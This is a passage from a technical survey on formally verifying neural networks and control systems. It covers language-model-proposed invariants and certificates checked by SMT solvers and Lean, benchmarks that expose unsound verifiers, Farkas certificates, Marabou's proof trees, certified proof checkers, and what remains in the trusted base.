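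With GPT-4 proposing invariants, Wu and colleagues' tool solved 107 of 133 small programs with one loop each. The verifier ESBMC alone solved 68, and Code2Inv, an earlier system that trained a network to propose invariants, solved 92. The tool also solved 25 of 47 competition programs that Wu and colleagues had chosen because ESBMC and another leading verifier could not solve them within ten minutes. The solved programs took an average of 4.7 proposals in the first set and 7.2 in the second, and one program took 90.

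The soundness theorem for these rules assumes that the verifier never gives a wrong answer. Wu and colleagues rely on widely tested tools to meet this assumption, but Manino and colleagues got wrong answers from software verifiers on neural network code, so the assumption can fail.

### Two proofs for one certificate

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies the same division of work to systems described by equations. It uses Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel, a small program, checks every step of a finished proof. A complete result needs a proof of the general theorem that the certificate's conditions imply safety or stability, and a proof that the particular candidate meets those conditions.

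Cao and colleagues proved the general theorems in Lean once, for all candidates. This guards against mistakes such as Prajna and Jadbabaie's weaker barrier condition, which x³ satisfies for a system that reaches its unsafe states. The theorem with that condition is false, so nobody could have proved it in Lean. *LLM2Cert* uses the strict version of the condition.

As printed, one of the theorems seems to be missing an assumption. It gives conditions under which every run of a discrete-time system from a region converges to the origin. Suppose the next state is (x + 1)/2 when x is above 1, and x/2 otherwise. With V(x) = |x| and the region from −2 to 2, every printed condition holds, since V falls at each step except at the origin. But a run from 2 goes to 1.5, 1.25, 1.125 and so on, approaching 1 instead of 0. The theorem needs the update rule to be continuous, so the Lean version presumably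 includes that or a similar assumption. The omission doesn't affect the results, because all 12 tasks of this type in the paper's benchmark run in continuous time.

### From proposal to proof

A fixed specification gives the equations, the domain, the starting and unsafe states where the task has them, and any limits on the controller. The search then goes as follows:

1. A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, proposes a formula for the certificate and, if the task needs one, a controller.
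2. A program turns the candidate into obligations, one for each premise of the relevant theorem.
3. The program tests the obligations at up to 5,000 sampled states. A violation rejects the candidate. A clean sample proves nothing, so the obligations still go on to the next stage.
4. SMT solvers search for a violation of each obligation, for up to 30 seconds. UNSAT proves the obligation and SAT rejects the candidate.
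5. The model tries to write a Lean proof of each obligation that is still open. These include obligations that the solvers can't express and those for which dReal answered δ-SAT, which leaves the exact question undecided.

If a candidate fails, the model receives the counterexamples or error messages and proposes another, up to a total of five candidates within 40 minutes. The model can also send some obligations directly to Lean. A poor choice of obligations wastes time but can't produce a false proof. The same is true of a poor choice of which case to split in a network verifier.

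The model can't alter a candidate or its obligations while the program checks them. In Lean, the program supplies the theorem and all the definitions, and the model writes only the proof, so it can't make its task easier by shrinking the domain or dropping a condition.

Lean's kernel can accept a proof even if the user has left a step unproved by writing "sorry" or has declared a new axiom. A proof that declared 0 = 1 as an axiom could establish anything. An audit therefore lists everything an accepted proof depends on, and rejects the proof if it contains "sorry" or uses an axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones.

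Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, applies the same test to certificates about the software around a language model. Unlike Cao and colleagues, Koomullil permits further assumptions if the certificate declares them, such as that a model has correctly judged whether a document supports a claim. The certificate is then only as reliable as that judgement, although a reader can at least see the dependence.

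In some tasks, the model chooses part of the claim. For example, 11 of the 13 tasks that require an invariant set don't specify any states that the set must contain, so a tiny region around a stable equilibrium could pass. The proof would be correct but would give little information about how the system behaves in normal use.

### The worked example

The paper follows one system through all the stages. Its state is a point (x₁, x₂) in the plane, which moves according to

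ẋ₁ = x₂ + u₀

ẋ₂ = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₁

The controller sets u₀ and u₁, each between −1 and 1. Runs start within 0.6 of the origin, and the unsafe states lie within 1 of (2, 2). The model proposed the barrier B = 1 − x₁² − x₂², which is zero on the circle of radius 1 and positive inside it. It also proposed the controller u₀ = −x₁/(1 + x₁²) and u₁ = −x₂/(1 + x₂²).

This candidate has four obligations:

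- **The controller stays within its limits.** The fraction t/(1 + t²) always lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so it does.
- **B is at least zero at every starting state.** It is at least 1 − 0.36 = 0.64 there.
- **B is negative at every unsafe state.** These states are at least 2√2 − 1, or about 1.83, from the origin, so B is below −2.3.
- **B is increasing wherever it equals zero.** A run that reaches the circle then turns back inside.

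The first three obligations contain only polynomials and fractions of polynomials. The solver cvc5 proved the one about the controller, and Z3 proved the two about starting and unsafe states. The last obligation contains a cosine, which Z3 and Yices don't support. cvc5 ran out of time on it. dReal supports cosines, but it needs a finite range for each variable, and the domain here is the whole plane.

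The model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, after one that used a wrong name for a known result and one that applied a result incorrectly. The proof writes the rate of change of B as

2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (−1.4 + 0.2x₁²)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂²

On the circle, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so neither square exceeds 1. The first two terms are therefore at least x₁² and x₂², and their sum is at least 1. The product x₁x₂ lies between −1/2 and 1/2, so the third term is at least −0.7. The last term can't be negative, because a cosine is never below −1. The rate is therefore at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and B increases everywhere on the circle.

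The solvers could probably have proved this obligation. The condition B = 0 forces both variables to lie between −1 and 1, so the program could have given dReal those ranges without changing the question. The rate is at least 0.3, far above dReal's tolerance of 0.001, so dReal would probably have returned UNSAT. The program could also have replaced cos x₁ with a new variable between −1 and 1. The resulting formula is stricter than the original, contains no cosine, and is still true. Lean made up for the program's limited translation into the solvers' language.

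### How many systems it verified

Cao and colleagues built a benchmark of 105 tasks, called DynaCertBench. They took 80 from earlier work, made 11 by extending earlier systems, and designed 14 with five to ten state variables. The table gives the number of tasks that each version of the method verified:

| Version | Earlier work (80) | Extended (11) | New (14) | Total (105) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
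| One proposal, no feedback | 54 | 4 | 5 | 63 |
| SMT solvers only | 53 | 3 | 1 | 57 |
| Lean only | 57 | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Full method | 66 | 7 | 8 | 81 |

The figure of 63 counts the full method's successes that needed no feedback, not the results of a separate run. Those first proposals could use both the solvers and Lean, which is why they did better than repeated attempts with only one kind of checker. Feedback raised the full method's total from 63 to 81, and removing one kind of checker lowered it from 81 to 57 or 60.

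The 24 failures reduce completeness but not soundness. In six of them, the model never produced a candidate that the program could read. In most of the other 18, the search for a Lean proof ran out of time.

Cao and colleagues also tried to prove each of the 81 successful certificates again with the solvers alone and with Lean alone, allowing 15 minutes per obligation. The solvers proved all 41 certificates for polynomial systems but only 18 of the other 40. Lean proved 30 of the polynomial ones and 34 of the others. The solvers took about 4 seconds per successful certificate, compared with almost 10 minutes for Lean.

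Detailed error messages helped the model repair many more of its failed Lean proofs. Its first proof had failed for 26 obligations. It repaired one of these when it was told only that the proof had failed, 17 when it was given the compiler's raw output, and 21 when it was given organised messages that also suggested relevant known results.

### The solvers are still trusted

Cao and colleagues say that their method seeks a Lean proof "rather than only a solver verdict". But the 81 certificates have 296 obligations in total, and in the main run the only evidence for 253 of them is a solver's UNSAT answer, which the program accepts without a proof that Lean's kernel can check. In the worked example, Lean proves that the four conditions imply safety, but three of the conditions depend on cvc5 and Z3.

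A bug in one of the solvers could therefore let a false certificate through. So could a mistake in translating an obligation into the solver's language, because the solver would then prove a different formula. In the repeat test, 64 of the 81 certificates passed with every obligation proved in Lean, so these don't need the solvers. The guarantee for the other 17 still depends on at least one solver, unless that solver also produces a proof that a simpler program can check.

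### Rechecking earlier methods

Many published certificates satisfy relaxed conditions, such as ones that exclude a small region around the equilibrium. Cao and colleagues ran five earlier methods on the 51 benchmark systems that at least one of them supports, then rechecked the results under the original conditions. Three of the five share an author with *LLM2Cert*: FOSSIL 2.0, the method of Vertovec and colleagues, and a Z3 search for polynomial certificates. The other two are a program trained by reinforcement learning to write formulas, and SynNLF, which trains polynomial Lyapunov functions and checks them by numerical sum-of-squares optimisation.

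| Method | Systems tried | Verified under its own conditions | Still accepted under unrelaxed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOSSIL 2.0 | 49 | 8 | 5 |
| Vertovec and colleagues | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| SynNLF | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Polynomial search | 8 | 0 | none to recheck |
| At least one method | 51 | 19 | 11 |

The checks on four of the eight certificates, three from FOSSIL and one from the reinforcement-learning method, ended with δ-SAT, which does not prove the certificates false. If the check includes the equilibrium, dReal returns δ-SAT for any Lyapunov function, even a valid one such as V(x) = x², because V is smaller than dReal's tolerance close to the equilibrium.

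The other four came from SynNLF. The paper says they "fail the strict recheck", but this means only that the recheck did not prove them. The appendix explains that Cao and colleagues treated indefinite results from sum-of-squares optimisation as inconclusive, and it reports no counterexample for any of the four. A polynomial can also be non-negative everywhere without being a sum of squares, so failing to write it as one doesn't show that it is negative anywhere.

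On the same 51 systems, LLM2Cert verified 40, including 23 that no earlier method had verified even under that method's own conditions. It did not resolve two systems that an earlier method had verified. Its lead under the unrelaxed conditions, 40 to 11, partly reflects its access to Lean, because the recheck of the earlier methods' certificates used only the kind of checker each method already had. In LLM2Cert's run, eight obligations of the successful certificates also ended with δ-SAT, and Lean proved all eight. Some of the earlier methods' rejected certificates might also have passed with Lean.

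### BarrierBench and the difficulty of the tasks

*BarrierBench* (2025) reports a higher success rate, 90 per cent on 100 systems. Its language model looks up barriers that worked for similar systems, proposes a new one, and revises it after feedback from a verifier. The model can also design a controller together with the barrier. Solvers did the final checking. Cao and colleagues regard this setup as equivalent to their own solver-only version, which verified 54 per cent of their tasks.

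The two percentages are not comparable, because the tasks differ. *BarrierBench* covers only safety. Cao and colleagues kept 32 of its 100 systems for their own benchmark. They dropped 54 because the equations were simpler than they looked; in some, for example, a controller could cancel the difficult terms. They dropped most of the other 14 because they closely resembled other systems in the set.

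*BarrierBench* also replaced functions such as the sine with polynomial approximations before checking several systems. This raises the same problem as the approximated sine in Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan's cart. All ten systems that *BarrierBench* left unsolved contain sines, cosines, exponentials or similar functions, and LLM2Cert verified eight of them in their exact form.

The newer benchmark also contains some easy tasks. In 17 of the 32 systems from *BarrierBench*, every state variable has its own control input, and the printed task sets no limit on the inputs. A controller can then cancel the system's own dynamics and move the state straight towards the origin, which makes a circle or sphere of suitable size a valid barrier. The proofs are still sound, but the success rate overstates how well the model finds certificates for difficult systems. The extended tasks address this by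 limiting the controls in some of the same systems, and the full method verified seven of those 11 tasks.

### What this means for neural networks

Neural networks play almost no part in these tests. In one task, a single tanh unit controls an inverted pendulum through the formula u = 20 tanh(−23.3θ − 5.3ω), where θ is the angle and ω the speed of rotation. Another task involves a ten-unit Hopfield network, a kind of recurrent network. Cao and colleagues don't give results for individual systems, so it is unclear whether the method verified either one. A third system originally had a tanh unit as its controller, but that controller did not keep the system at rest at the origin, so the benchmark task is to find a new one. The certificates are not networks either, because the model is instructed to propose short formulas.

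The soundness argument would still apply to a system with a large network, because the network's output is a definite function of the state and the obligations remain exact statements. The success rate would probably be lower, though. The Lean proof in the worked example needed only a few simple bounds on a short formula. The largest of the steering networks that Zhou and Tripakis tested has 2,048 ReLU units, and its trained weights don't give similarly simple bounds. SMT solvers would struggle too, since Z3 timed out on all but the smallest of those networks.

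Combining a language model with the bridge method would be more promising. The model could propose both the invariant and the bridge, a network verifier could prove that the network's actions satisfy the bridge, and Lean could prove that those actions preserve the invariant. None of these papers tests that combination, and the network verifier would become part of the trusted base. Cao and colleagues cite recent work that defines neural networks in Lean and checks bounds for learned controllers there. That work might eventually let Lean's kernel check the network's part of the proof as well.

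## What if the checker itself is wrong?

If a solver wrongly returns UNSAT for a preservation query, a false invariant passes, and no later step will catch it. Solvers and network verifiers are large programs with ordinary bugs, and they also make the rounding errors that the attacks described earlier exploited. Testing finds some of these bugs. A stronger remedy is to have the verifier record its reasoning as a proof certificate, which a much simpler program can check.

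### Networks with planted counterexamples

A false "safe" answer is usually discovered only when another tool finds a counterexample. In the 2023 network verification competition, Marabou reported proofs for every query about a set of vision transformers, a type of image network, and no competitor found a counterexample. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

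In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) recount this episode and offer a test that doesn't depend on other tools. They trained 26 small networks to have known counterexamples. Each network sorts inputs of 10, 25 or 75 numbers into two classes, and the verifier must determine whether the class can change when every number in a given input moves by at most 0.2 (0.5 for some networks). For ten inputs per network, the researchers chose a nearby point at random and trained the network to misclassify it, so a verifier that declares any of these ten safe is wrong. Another ten inputs have no planted counterexample, so that developers can't assume every input has one.

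Most verifiers first run an attack program, and an easily found counterexample would end the test before any proof began. The network must therefore misclassify the planted point but classify almost everything around it correctly. Training increases the wrong class's lead at the planted point only until it reaches 0.01, because a larger lead tends to make the point easier to find. Elsewhere, an attack program repeatedly searches for misclassified inputs, and the network trains on them.

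Ordinary training of this kind uses only the latest attack, and correcting one weak spot often reopens another. Zhou and colleagues instead train on the results of the last 300 rounds. Across four settings, training on the latest round or the latest ten produced no hidden counterexamples, while training on the last 300 produced an average of 5.8 to 10 per network, out of a possible ten.

Much stronger attacks still missed 206 of the 260 planted points. Zhou and colleagues measured how far the planted points were from correctly classified inputs in two networks, and the average distance was less than 0.001.

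### Which verifiers made false claims

The researchers tested four verifiers, two of them with two ways of splitting a query into cases, and one in two versions. Their percentages work out to these numbers of false proofs:

| Verifier | False "safe" claims | Type of network |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | average pooling |
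| NeuralSAT, splitting on units | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | tanh units, vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | |
| PyRAT | 0 | |

The zeros are weaker evidence of soundness than they look, because PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced no proofs, true or false, on some of the networks. They couldn't read the transformers, and they proved nothing on the pooling and tanh networks, even for the points without a planted counterexample.

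The pooling errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, a library that the two verifiers use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a window across its input and averages the values inside. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width, so it gave wrong bounds, without warning, for a layer whose window is three pixels wide but moves one pixel at a time. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the bug, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspect its link to the optimisation program Gurobi, but the exact cause is still unknown.

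Zhou and Tripakis's bridge method relies on the same library, but this bug wouldn't have affected it because their networks have no pooling layers.

Passing the benchmark doesn't show that a verifier is sound. Zhou and colleagues also deliberately inserted bugs into a verifier and tested it on four of the networks. One bug shrank the range of inputs, along with the bounds on the network's internal values. The planted counterexamples lie within 2 per cent of the edge of the permitted range, so shrinking it by 3 per cent leaves them out. Yet the verifier made no false claims until the shrinkage reached at least 26 per cent, probably because these networks are so hard to verify that even the faulty verifier couldn't complete a proof. Another bug randomly discarded some of the cases that still needed a proof, and the benchmark exposed it only when the verifier discarded at least 38 per cent of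 new cases.

### What the competition can detect

The annual competition has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because nobody knows the right answer to most of its queries. Ladner and colleagues explain that when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply a valid counterexample. A false "safe" answer therefore earns full points unless a competing tool supplies one.

In 2026, on the transformer benchmark from 2023, a tool called ACT reported that all 200 queries were safe, while the next-best tool proved 123. The same pattern of results in 2023 came from a bug. ACT may be right, and its developers include a test that compares computed bounds with sample runs to detect unsoundness. But the benchmark's designers removed nearly all the queries for which an attack could find a counterexample, and they warn that this version may not reveal unsound verifiers.

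Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling and numerical search, without attempting a proof. It answers "safe" if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox nevertheless earned the maximum score on two benchmarks, where 79 of its 92 correct answers were "safe".

Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result on the main track's 3,373 queries. The published totals combine false "safe" claims with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't measure unsoundness directly. Agate had 955 incorrect results, and its developer reports that a late bug corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results, nnenum had 58, and α,β-CROWN had one. On the competition's version of SoundnessBench, NeuralSAT received eight penalties and α,β-CROWN received one.

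Twelve queries were about neural safety certificates, with the system's equations and controller built into the network. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. The tool nnenum, which Teuber and colleagues used for their aircraft proofs, settled three and received a penalty on a fourth.

When tools share code, their agreement is weak evidence. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists "safe" answers to each of SoundnessBench queries 23 to 25 from α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the two tools that shared the pooling bug.

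Contradictory answers can also both earn full points. Suppose the property is that an output stays below 20, and the true maximum is 19.99995. One tool proves the property, and another submits the input that gives 19.99995 as a counterexample. Under the 2026 rules, this input earns full points because its output is within 0.0001 of a violation, but it doesn't count against the proof. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, since the tools and the reference program round differently.

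The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, made no recorded errors. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, so the verifier itself came from an untrusted generator. Its clean record on these queries is encouraging but doesn't prove that the code is sound. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs of "safe" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition.

### Farkas' lemma

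For linear conditions, a proof that no solution exists can be a short list of numbers. Take the three inequalities x + y ≤ 1, x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1. Written with "≤" throughout, they become

x + y ≤ 1, −x ≤ −1, −y ≤ −1.

Multiplying each of the three inequalities by 1 and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, because the left sides cancel and the right sides add up to −1. This is false, so no values of x and y can satisfy all three. The multipliers 1, 1, 1 are the certificate, and anyone can check it by addition.

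Farkas' lemma says that such a certificate always exists when it is needed. Write the inequalities as Az ≤ b, where A is a matrix, b is a vector and z is the vector of variables. They have no real solution exactly when some vector λ satisfies

λ ≥ 0, λᵀA = 0 and λᵀb < 0.

Soundness requires only that a certificate rule out any solution. If z were a solution, then 0 = λᵀAz ≤ λᵀb < 0, which is impossible. The converse, that a certificate exists whenever there is no solution, is harder to prove but matters only for completeness.

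The solver that finds the multipliers doesn't have to be reliable. If someone changes them to 1, 1, 2, the sum is −y ≤ −2, which is not a contradiction, so the checker rejects them. The checker accepts 2, 2, 2 because they give 0 ≤ −2, which also proves that there is no solution.

The checker must also reject negative multipliers. The inequalities x ≤ 2 and −x ≤ −1 have solutions, such as x = 1.5. Yet multiplying both by −1 without reversing the inequality signs, then adding the results, would give the contradiction 0 ≤ −1.

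Marabou uses a variant in which the network's linear operations are equations and every variable has a lower and an upper bound. For the example, let s = x + y, so that x + y − s = 0, with x and y between 1 and 5 and s between −5 and 1. Multiplying the equation by −1 gives −x − y + s = 0, but within the bounds the left side is at most −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which is a contradiction. With a multiplier of 1, the upper limit is 15, which gives no contradiction.

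In this form the multipliers can have any sign, because a true equation remains true whatever number multiplies it. As with the dual variables earlier, a bad choice can only fail to prove the result. A slightly rounded multiplier often still works. In the example, −0.99 gives a limit of −0.99, which is below zero.

### Marabou's proof tree

A network isn't linear, so one list of multipliers is usually not enough. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett, Zhang and Katz extended Marabou to produce complete proofs. Each proof is a tree. Each branching point splits the problem by whether one ReLU unit is active or inactive, and each leaf contains a contradiction.

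The toy recurrent network gives a small example. Its output is v = ReLU(m + x), and the candidate invariant m ≤ 3(t − 1) is supposed to prove that v stays below 16 for five steps. The safety obligation asks whether v can be 16 or more. The tree has one split:

- If m + x ≥ 0, then v = m + x. Add m − 3t ≤ −3, three times t ≤ 5, x ≤ 3, v − m − x ≤ 0 and −v ≤ −16. The variables cancel, and the result is 0 ≤ −1.
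- If m + x ≤ 0, then v = 0. Adding v ≤ 0 and −v ≤ −16 gives 0 ≤ −16.

The checker must confirm both that each leaf contains a contradiction and that the branches cover every case. A proof that omitted the first branch would appear to show that v can never be positive.

Verifiers also derive new bounds, which a proof can include as lemmas. In the example, the inequalities on m, t and x imply m + x ≤ 15. A ReLU whose input is at most 15 has an output of at most 15, which contradicts v ≥ 16 without any split. The proof records the multipliers that establish m + x ≤ 15 and the rule that bounds the ReLU's output. The checker uses the multipliers to recompute the first bound and confirms that the rule is on a fixed list of sound rules.

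Isac and colleagues report that, on networks for aircraft collision avoidance, proof production succeeded in almost all cases and added little to the running time.

### A checker with its own proof

Marabou's original checker is far simpler than Marabou, but it is a C++ program that uses floating-point numbers. An ordinary programming error could make it accept a bad proof, and so could rounding. Consider these four inequalities:

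x ≤ 10¹⁶, y ≤ 1, −x ≤ −10¹⁶, −y ≤ −0.5.

The constraints x ≤ 10¹⁶, y ≤ 1, −x ≤ −10¹⁶ and −y ≤ −0.5 have a solution, x = 10¹⁶ and y = 0.75. Adding them with all multipliers equal to 1 gives 0 ≤ 0.5, which is true and so doesn't rule out a solution. But a checker that adds the right sides from left to right in double precision loses the 1 and gets 0 ≤ −0.5. Because that inequality is false, the checker would accept the multipliers as a proof that no solution exists.

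In 2025, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues addressed both problems in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. They wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in Imandra, a programming language combined with a theorem prover, so they could prove theorems about the checker itself. The checker calculates with exact numbers, and they proved that whenever it accepts a proof, the query has no solution.

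This theorem covers every proof that the checker reads, so nobody has to trust Marabou's search, its arithmetic or its use of outside solvers. A mistake in Marabou usually produces a proof that the checker rejects. But the theorem applies only to the query that the checker receives, so someone must still show that this query describes the right network.

### Cost and proof size

Exact arithmetic is slower than floating-point arithmetic. Multiplying two 53-bit numbers exactly can give a 106-bit result, and the numbers can keep growing as the calculation continues.

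The number of leaves matters more. If every branch splits on k units, the tree has 2ᵏ leaves, and each leaf needs its own multipliers. For a network with 300 units, a vector with one double-precision number per unit takes 2.4 kilobytes, so a million leaves would take 2.4 gigabytes, not counting the lemmas.

Many of the lemmas are unnecessary, because a verifier derives bounds that might help and the final contradictions may use only a few of them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, a 2025 paper by Isac and colleagues, describes a method that traces which facts each contradiction depends on and removes the rest. The method then looks for dependencies that the proof can also do without. Its best version made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and reduced checking time by 30 to 88 per cent, but verification took 7 to 20 per cent longer.

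The program that shortens a proof doesn't need to be reliable either. If it removes a lemma that the proof needs, the checker rejects the result.

### Other ways to produce a proof

Zhou and colleagues object that proof production is tied to one verifier and can't test most of the others. In *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer propose a format that different verifiers can share, which records the tree of active and inactive units that many verifiers already build while searching. They proved their checking algorithm correct and tested it on 400 problems. The tree doesn't include Farkas multipliers, so the checker has to establish the contradiction at each leaf itself. This makes it do more work than Marabou's checker, and any solver it uses for this must also be trusted.

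Some verifiers first replace a large network with a simpler one whose behaviour is meant to cover that of the original. A proof about the simpler network applies to the original only if this simplification is sound. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, by Elboher, Isac and colleagues, adds a second proof that it is. An existing tool such as Marabou can supply the proof about the simpler network.

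In TorchLean, a 2026 framework for the proof assistant Lean, the user defines the network in Lean, and the same definition is used both to run the network and to prove things about it. Usually, separate programs run and analyse the network, and they may interpret a layer differently, as in the pooling bug. TorchLean also defines 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so theorems can account for rounding. It checks interval and linear bounds of the type auto_LiRPA computes, and its examples include Lyapunov-style conditions for neural controllers.

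These systems prove different things:

| System | What the check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Marabou's C++ checker | The proof tree appears valid in floating-point arithmetic | Bugs and rounding in the checker |
| Imandra checker | The query has no solution in real numbers | Whether the query matches the network |
| Shared tree format | Every case leads to a contradiction | The checker's code and any solver it uses |
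| Proofs of simplification | The simpler network covers the original | The proof about the simpler network |
| TorchLean | Bounds hold for a network defined in Lean | Whether the deployed system matches that definition |

ProveSound and Murray's certifier, described earlier, rely on a one-time proof that a bounding rule or a whole method is sound, so individual queries don't need certificates. This avoids storing proofs, but the program that runs must match the one in the theorem.

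### The full chain for one invariant

These parts can be combined into a complete proof for the toy recurrent network. The designer first fixes the statement: the network, a memory that starts at 0, inputs between −3 and 3, five steps, and an output that must stay below 16. A generator proposes the invariant m ≤ 3(t − 1). A program then builds the three obligations from the designer's statement, and an untrusted solver supplies a certificate for each.

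The two leaves above already prove safety. Initiation and preservation need three more contradictions:

| Obligation | Inequalities, with multipliers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Initiation | m ≤ 0 (1), −t ≤ −1 (3), 3t − m < 3 (1) | 0 < 0 |
| Preservation, m + x ≥ 0 | m − 3t ≤ −3 (1), x ≤ 3 (1), v − m − x ≤ 0 (1), 3t − v < 0 (1) | 0 < 0 |
| Preservation, m + x ≤ 0 | v ≤ 0 (1), −t ≤ −1 (3), 3t − v < 0 (1) | 0 < −3 |

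The last inequality in each row negates the bound. It is strict, so a sum of 0 < 0 is already a contradiction. These five short sums and the induction theorem from the first section prove the property for every run of the network.

Now suppose the generator proposes m ≤ t − 1 and claims that the output stays below 10. The solver can still supply certificates for initiation and safety. In the preservation case where m + x ≥ 0, the same multipliers give 0 < 2, which isn't a contradiction. No other multipliers can work, because t = 1, m = 0, x = 3 and v = 3 satisfy all the inequalities. A buggy solver might still answer UNSAT, but it couldn't supply a valid certificate.

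### What remains in the trusted base

Even with a verified checker, several things can still make the final claim wrong.

The property and the model of the system stay in the trusted base, because no checker can verify whether 16 was the right limit or whether a real input could reach 4.

The translation from the network and specification files to inequalities must also be correct. In the toy network, five inputs of 3 produce an output of exactly 15, so the claim that the output stays below 15 is false. To find this counterexample, the query must use v ≥ 15. If a translator writes v > 15 instead, the query has no solution, and the checker will correctly accept a certificate of that even though the original claim is false. Ladner and colleagues note that the competition's old specification format had no standard parser, so each tool interpreted it slightly differently. A new version, released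 in 2026, has a formal grammar and shared parsers. It also allows a query to use several networks, or one network several times, which is necessary for checking preservation when the invariant is itself a network.

A certificate wouldn't necessarily have caught the pooling bug. If the inequalities described the layer correctly, the false bounds would have failed the check. But if the program that wrote the inequalities had contained the same mistake about the window, the proof would have been valid for a different network from the one in use.

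The certificates above also concern real numbers, so the obligations must either allow for rounding, as described earlier, or use a model of floating-point arithmetic such as TorchLean's. Finally, the checker depends on the theorem prover that verified it, the compiler, and the computer that runs it. Many other people rely on and test these, so an unnoticed error is less likely but still possible.

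No published system seems to join every part of this chain for a neural network and an invariant from an untrusted generator. Cao and colleagues come close for systems described by short formulas, because Lean can check most of their certificates in full, but their tests involve almost no neural networks. Daggitt and colleagues connect a proof about the whole system to a condition on its network, but they still have to trust the network verifier's answer.

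The certified checker could supply that missing step. Daggitt and colleagues did one version of their car proof in Imandra, the system the checker is written in. To connect the proof to the checker, someone would have to prove that Marabou's query is equivalent to the condition on the car's network, and that the network file contains the network in the query.
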